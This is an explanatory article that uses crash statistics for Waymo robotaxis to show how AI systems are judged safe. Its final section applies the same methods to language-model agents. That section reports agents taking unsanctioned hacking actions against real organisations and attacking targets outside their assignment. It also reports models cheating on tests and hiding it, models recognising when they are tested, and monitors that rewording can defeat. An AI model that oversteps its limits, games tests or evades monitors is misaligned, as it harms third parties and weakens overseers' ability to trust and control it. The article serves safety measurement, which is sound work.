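The largest public record of driverless cars also depends on reviewers' judgement. Operators of automated vehicles in the United States have had to report crashes to the federal government since 2021, and until mid-2025 they had to include contacts too slight for most human drivers to report. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) sorted through these reports to compare Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers.

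### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known name. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat.

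The comparison data for human drivers were police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years. They excluded freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet operate.

The Waymos had 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, so the Waymos' rate was 68% lower. The exact 95% Poisson interval for the Waymos is 49.3 to 81.7 crashes, or 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles. At the human rate, they would have had about 203 crashes, so chance cannot explain the overall difference. The interval assumes that crashes are independent, although all the cars share their software. But even if clustering made the variance four times as large, the upper end of the interval would be only about 1.9 crashes per million miles.

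The cities differ widely:

| City | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 million | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 |

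Austin's record is too short to show whether robotaxis there crash more or less often than human drivers. It is compatible with a crash rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Even a record with no crashes, instead of two, would not have settled the question, because human drivers would have a 14% chance of covering the same distance without a crash.

Streetsblog NYC (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the small gap in San Francisco. About 53% of the human crashes in the city's police records involve an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so many minor crashes in San Francisco probably never reach the records. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 75% lower than the human rate, though Waymo had only five such crashes.

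A low overall crash rate does not establish a low rate for every kind of crash. The Waymos had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times the human rate.

### Could the reviewers have got it wrong?

The choice of which crashes to count could in principle reverse the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles, which is well above the human figure. Counting only the 25 that the reviewers were sure about lowers the rate to 0.5 per million miles.

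Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if the reviewers had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 crashes they dismissed, which is unlikely. Across all companies, the reports mention police involvement in 16% of the rejected crashes. If the same share applies to Waymo and all of those crashes should have counted, its total rises to about 113 crashes, or 2.3 per million miles, which is still 44% below the human rate. However, the companies wrote the crash descriptions themselves and redacted parts of nearly all of them.

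Human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so correcting for this would widen the gap between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a longer record covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which adds Atlanta to the four cities. Waymo compares crash rates on surface streets and focuses on outcomes that depend less on judgement, such as whether an airbag deployed. The counts below follow from the reductions it reports.

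| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

With only three serious crashes, the 95% could really be anything from 85% to 99%, but it could not be zero.

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.49. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. IIHS uses whole urban areas without this weighting. In San Francisco, where the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, Waymo's benchmark is five times as high as IIHS's.

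Waymo and IIHS also count Waymo's injury crashes differently. Waymo includes nearly every alleged injury and finds 0.67 crashes per million miles, while IIHS finds 0.28 for its earlier period. In the comparison least favorable to Waymo, which uses Waymo's higher count and IIHS's lower human benchmark, Waymo's rate is still 55% lower overall and 47% to 63% lower in each of the four cities. The choice of method therefore affects the size of the difference but not its direction.

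Anyone can check the crash counts, because Waymo lists the federal report number of each crash. The mileage figures come only from Waymo, and IIHS also relies on them. For its crash rate to be as high as that of human drivers, Waymo would have to have reported three times its actual mileage.

### What 271 million miles show about deaths

Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. More than 39,000 people die on American roads each year, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the rate is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about 3.3 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

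This national rate is a poor match for Waymo's record, because it includes freeways and counts people killed, while Waymo counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash. If two human drivers collide and one dies, that is one death but two vehicles in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison. On the surface streets they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At this rate, Waymo's cars would have been in six fatal crashes.

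| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo | Upper bound per 100 million miles (95% confidence) | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 15% |

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It reports three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless a police report is missing. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes up to the end of 2024. Informal counts put the deaths since then at two, both in crashes that other drivers reportedly caused. If these counts are right, the record suggests a lower death rate than for human drivers, but the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

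Leaving crashes that somebody else caused out of the robotaxi figures would be unfair unless the human figures left them out too. Whether to count such crashes is also a question for those after June 2026. In Dallas, a man died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). In Los Angeles, Waymo said a car hit a pedestrian and then swerved into a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026).

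More driving will show whether Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers, if the true difference is large. Waymo said in June that its cars drive over 4 million miles a week. If their rate is half the human one, a test would need about 880 million miles to have an 82% chance of showing an improvement. At the current pace, the cars would reach that total in roughly three more years.

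Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Besides the usual doubts about simulators, the simulation covers only crashes that humans had, so it cannot reveal new kinds that the software might cause.

### Which human drivers?

The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average does not make a car safe, but they regard the average as a fair description of how people drive. Waymo defends the comparison in a similar way, saying that it aims to measure the effect on present traffic.

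Waymo's cars could look worse than human drivers if the comparison group were safer than average. By Waymo's figures, a group of drivers would need an injury-crash rate 5.6 times lower than average to match its cars. Under the harshest combination above, 2.2 times lower would be enough. Sober, attentive drivers might manage that, but their rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The newness of Waymo's cars seems to explain little of their advantage. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

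Robotaxis can also be compared with professional drivers. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* claimed that Waymo's rate of serious and fatal crashes was one and a half times that of New York's taxis and ride-hail cars, but warned that the mileage was too limited for a firm conclusion. The researchers later retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's crash data, according to an editor's note to Nessen (2026). Even perfect data would have given little support for the comparison, because there were so few serious crashes. If Waymo has had three, its true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times that rate. A City Journal opinion piece against the report observed that it had largely conceded that robotaxis are safer than the typical driver, but how they compare with professional drivers is still unresolved.

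### Empty cars, remote helpers and new software

Of the 64 Waymos that crashed, 31 had no occupants to injure. Six of those 31 crashes caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the car had passengers. If the rate had been as high for empty cars as for occupied ones, the total would rise from 21 to about 29, or 0.58 per million miles. That is still 61% below the human rate for known injuries. Waymo adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes did.

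Miles driven without passengers matter more if robotaxis add to total traffic. But Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replace before the number of injury crashes rose.

Remote assistance, which lets a car in a confusing situation request information from a person at Waymo, does not affect the comparison either. But it means the record measures the controller together with its onboard monitor and these helpers, and does not show how the controller would perform without them. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance programme follows industry practice. If the company later had fewer helpers per car, the old crash rate might no longer apply.

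The record also averages over many versions of the software, though mostly later ones, since 80% of the miles in the IIHS study date from 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the crash rate per mile is falling. None of this can show that the next version will be better than a human driver. At 4 million miles a week, though, a version that caused more injury crashes would soon be noticed. Over a month's mileage, human drivers would have about 65 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars about 12 at their usual rate. A version that caused more deaths could go unnoticed for much longer, because even human drivers would have only about 0.4 fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo bases the release of each version on a separate safety case and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

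### New cities and the freeway ban

So far, Waymo's results have carried over to new cities. The IIHS study was inconclusive for Austin, but Waymo's data now cover 21 million miles there and show 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. In Atlanta, the reduction is 87%. New cities still provide little evidence about rarer events. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, compared with the 1.2 it expected for human drivers over that distance. At that rate, human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none.

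Robotaxis can run into problems when they start driving on a new type of road, as Waymo's did on freeways. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in California in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after its cars had driven into construction sites, recalled its vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere.

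None of the incidents behind the freeway ban caused a collision. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an account on a car enthusiasts' site, reports that a later recall filing lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a crash. A table of crash rates would therefore show zero for a fault that the regulator considered dangerous to construction workers. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the California DMV, the November incidents happened after Waymo had made corrections for similar ones in May. The three cars that entered the same closed zone are also an example of failures that are not independent.

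Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incidents concerning and welcomed the department's firmness, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). In the same report, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said automated cars are still safer than human drivers but often fail to understand context. Both can be right, because the crash figures come from surface streets and Waymo has not published enough freeway miles to tell whether its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways.

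### Companies without a mileage figure

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 comparable driverless crashes by Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, 32 of them in San Francisco. Cruise's crash rate there would match the city's human rate if it had driven about 13 million miles in the city, and exceed it if it had driven less, so the crash count alone is not enough to compare Cruise with human drivers.

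Companies don't have to publish mileage, so a company with a poor record can withhold its figures. Waymo's good results are therefore no evidence about driverless cars in general. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

That separation matters most for Tesla, which, like Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, claims that its technology is safer than human drivers. Most Teslas that steer themselves are supervised by a driver who must be ready to take over. That driver has the same role as the monitor in the earlier sections, so the crash record measures the software and the driver together. If one car's software creates a hazard every 10,000 miles and its driver averts 99% of them, while another's creates one every 1,000 miles and its driver averts 99.9%, both cars crash once every million miles on average.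 Without their drivers, the second car would crash ten times as often as the first.

The share of hazards that drivers avert varies, as a monitor's coverage does. IIHS warns that supervising a car is monotonous, that attention fades, and that many drivers trust the system too much. Drivers also choose where to switch the system on, so the miles it drives may be easier than average. Figures for supervised driving can show how safe the car is as people use it, if the comparison accounts for the type of road and the age of the car, but they cannot show how often the car would crash without supervision.

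Tesla's Cybercab is meant to drive without that supervision. The Los Angeles Times reports that federal investigators opened an inquiry into it one day after its launch in Austin. To compare it with Waymo's cars or with human drivers, outsiders would need records of its own crashes and driverless miles. They could not use the miles from supervised Teslas instead.

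## Which of these methods carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools to run commands, edit files, read web pages or send messages. It chooses each step after receiving the result of the last one. Like the controller in the example car, it learned its behaviour from data and has no specification, so most of the arithmetic from car testing applies to it unchanged.

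| In the car | In a language-model agent | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The model with its tools and instructions | New instructions can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same. |
| Monitor | A classifier or second model that reads the agent's actions | It reads commands and text instead of camera images. |
| Simulator | A sandbox, meaning an isolated computer with a staged task | It can run the same software as the real world, but the people in it are simulated. |
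| Operational profile | Real user traffic | The developer can record it, while outsiders usually cannot. |
| Scenario or trip | One run, from the task to the final result | A run can last from seconds to days. |

The failure-free rule still requires 2,995 clean runs for a bound of one in 1,000, which is expensive when runs are long. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which models had to break into a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 2,995 runs would cost about $500,000, and a bound of one in 100,000 would cost about $50 million.

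A sandbox has its own simulation bias, which can make a task easier or harder than it would be in reality. The simulated company had no security staff to respond to an attack, which made it easier to break into than many real companies. But it also had no employees and none of the old, forgotten systems that make many real networks vulnerable.

Judging whether a run succeeded is also harder than detecting a collision. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models for cheating, which it defined as completing a task by exploiting a flaw in the test. AISI found that all of them tried to cheat and did not reliably admit it when asked. A program that checks only the final result would count some of these runs as passes.

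### Ten of 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. The agents had access to the live internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

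Ten of 122 is 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 4% to 15%. The models differed widely:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% (10–36%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.1–15%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% (0–8%) |

The 8.2% therefore depends on how often AISI ran each model. If every model counted equally, the average would be 3.4%.

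The interval is also valid only if the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. If this dependence made the variance four times as large, the 122 runs would provide about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 1% to 25%.

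Even a precise figure would apply only to this challenge under these conditions. Developers do not offer the models to the public with the classifiers off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond it, although some agents went beyond the challenge even when they had everything they needed. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several they were not, but set no explicit rules for using the internet. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

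In terms of the earlier formula for p, the test estimates the failure rate within one class of task. If such tasks made up one in 10,000 user sessions and the conditions were the same as in the test, they would contribute about eight failures per million sessions. The 122 runs provide no information about the other sessions, where a failure rate of one in 100,000 would contribute about ten failures per million.

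### From a simulated 29% to a real rate

AISI next tested models in simulations, without live systems, and reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from a smaller set of tests, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The differences also illustrate why a clean record for one version is weak evidence about the next.

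Random error is the smaller problem, since about 320 independent runs are enough to estimate such a share to within five percentage points. To turn it into a real-world rate, testers would need every term of this sum:

real rate = share of sessions like the test × attack rate in those sessions × share of attacks that safeguards fail to stop + rate from all other sessions

The first term has to come from user traffic. Most people never ask an agent to test the security of a network.

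The second term is the 29.2% corrected for differences between the simulation and real use. One difference is the simulated user. Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Many real users would have refused permission. The instructions also affect the attack rate, which fell substantially when AISI stated that everything not on a list was off limits. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack under that instruction.

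The third term is one minus the coverage of the safeguards, which AISI had switched off. Testers would have to measure coverage on Astra's own attempts, because it depends on the controller.

Some invented numbers illustrate how uncertain the attack rate in real use is. If one in 10,000 sessions resembles the test, and the other conditions match the simulation, there would be 29 attacks per million sessions. If real users and clearer instructions also cut the attack rate to a tenth, and safeguards stop nine in ten attempts, there would be 0.3 attacks per million. Neither figure includes attacks in sessions that don't resemble the test.

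A single correction factor would not work, because different tests rank the models differently. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulation, Astra overstepped almost five times as often as Sol. Each result could be right for its own mix of tasks. The small test car's simulator was likewise too harsh on one track and too lenient in another room.

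Tests based on recorded work come closer to an operational profile. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its programming agent. The model Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the model Sol. These tasks represent work at OpenAI, which may differ from what customers do. The comparison counts flags, so it is fair only if the flagging program misses the same share of failures for both models.

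### When a model recognises the test

The main difference from cars is that a language model may recognise a test and act differently in it. Test cases may then fail to represent real use, even if testers drew them at random from it.

AISI named this as the main limitation of its Astra results, and OpenAI lists it among the limits of its own alignment tests. In another experiment, AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

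Suppose a model recognises nine in ten test runs as tests and never fails in those, but fails in one in 1,000 of the runs it does not recognise. The measured failure rate will be one in 10,000, and more tests of the same kind will only make that wrong figure more precise. The failure-free rule has the same weakness. If the model took only 300 of 2,995 clean runs for real use, they support a bound of one in 100 for real use, not the nominal one in 1,000.

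Tests can also overstate the rate of harmful behaviour, because a model that believes it is in a game may do things it would not do to real people. AISI could not establish how far the agents in the July incident believed they were in a fictional scenario, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. Testers therefore do not know whether to adjust a measured rate up or down.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) studies four models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It examines both whether a model can tell tests from real use and how inclined it is to do so. The difference matters because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested during ordinary work.

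### Rates too small to observe

The probability of a rare failure can be easier to estimate for a language model than for a car. A car either crashes in a scenario or does not, but a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Testers with access to these probabilities can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is, even if it never appears in testing.

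Wu and Hilton (2024) used this kind of internal information in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a small language model would rank a particular token first, given random inputs from a precisely defined distribution. The tokens they chose came first between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling, which car testers also use, searches for inputs that make the rare token likely.
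- Activation extrapolation runs ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores, and calculates how often the rare token's score would come out on top.

Both methods did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, the models had only a few layers and the target was a single token. Importance sampling also requires a formula for the probability of each input, and no such formula exists for real user traffic. Later work on larger models, such as that of Yang and colleagues, still requires a defined set of inputs.

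Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to predict from a small test what would happen after a release, when a model may receive thousands of times as many queries. For each query i, they estimate the probability pᵢ that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n queries is then

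1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few unusual queries often dominate this result, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the largest pᵢ grows as the number of queries increases. They take the largest values in the test, transform each into −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to these against the logarithm of the number of queries it takes to find a value that large. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of the largest probability by a constant factor. In an invented example, that factor is two-thirds:

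| Queries | Largest probability of the behaviour for any one query |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

Testers who sent each of the 1,000 queries once and read the answers would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But a million queries are forecast to include one with a 1.7% chance of producing the behaviour.

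Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and taking power-seeking actions. The forecast depends heavily on the slope of the line. In the example, changing the factor from two-thirds to 0.75 would lower the last figure to 0.3%, and changing it to 0.6 would raise the figure to 5%.

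The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution and that the linear trend continues beyond the data. Both assumptions fail if users learn which queries work and share them. Even small differences between test and real queries can matter. Levy and Perl cite a finding that minor changes in a request's form made leading models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5% to 20%.

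The calculation is much harder for long agent runs. An agent can reach the same harmful result through so many sequences of steps that testers cannot add up all their probabilities. They can instead repeat each task many times and count the harmful results, but measuring a probability of one in a million this way takes at least about a million runs.

### Monitors that read actions

Language-model agents are easier to monitor than cars in one respect, because a tool call is a discrete command with named inputs, so developers can write some rules exactly and check them by program. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to simulated agents that plan medical evacuations and military supply. Each agent must obey rules about where aircraft and records may go, in what order and how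 quickly things must happen, and what documents may contain.

A single step rarely breaks these rules on its own. For example, an aircraft may carry a protective medical marking, its cargo list may change, and it may cross the front line, but it may not cross with the marking while carrying ammunition. The monitor therefore keeps a record of earlier steps. It runs each new tool call on a copy of the simulated world, checks place, timing and content, and allows the call only if it breaks no rule. A simpler monitor that checked each call in isolation missed two-thirds of the violations and blocked a third of the harmless runs.

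| Test of the full monitor | Violations missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written violations | 0 of 9 | 0–29.9% |
| Randomly varied violations, per domain | none | 0–1.8% |
| Small language model given a malicious instruction | 0 of 12 episodes | 0–24.2% |
| Scripted planner that ignored the rules | 0 of 400 episodes | 0–1.0% |

Without the monitor, the language model reached a forbidden state in six of 12 episodes, and the scripted planner did so in 77% of 400 episodes. The monitor reduced the share of missions the scripted planner completed from 100% to 85%. In the failed missions, no permitted destination was available.

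The upper limit of 1.8% applies to variations on seven kinds of violation that Kekatos and colleagues devised themselves. They acknowledge that it does not cover an unknown range of attacks. When they looked for other ways to reach a forbidden result, they found three tools whose effects the monitor did not check, and an agent that could issue its own authorisation. They repaired both faults and repeated the tests. More test cases of the original seven kinds would not have revealed these faults, because coverage also depends on which tools pass through the monitor. The monitor checked content against a fixed list of words, so different wording could defeat it.

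Published miss rates for classifiers in actual use are estimated from small samples of real hazards. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a classifier that decides whether Anthropic's programming agent may take an action without asking the user. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

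For the 52 real cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 8% to 30%. Catching all 52 would only have supported a miss rate of at most 5.6%, and supporting a bound of 1% would take 299 hazards with no misses. There are more artificial cases, but they represent real leaks only as well as their designers anticipated them. The real cases also include only overstepping that users or the developer noticed.
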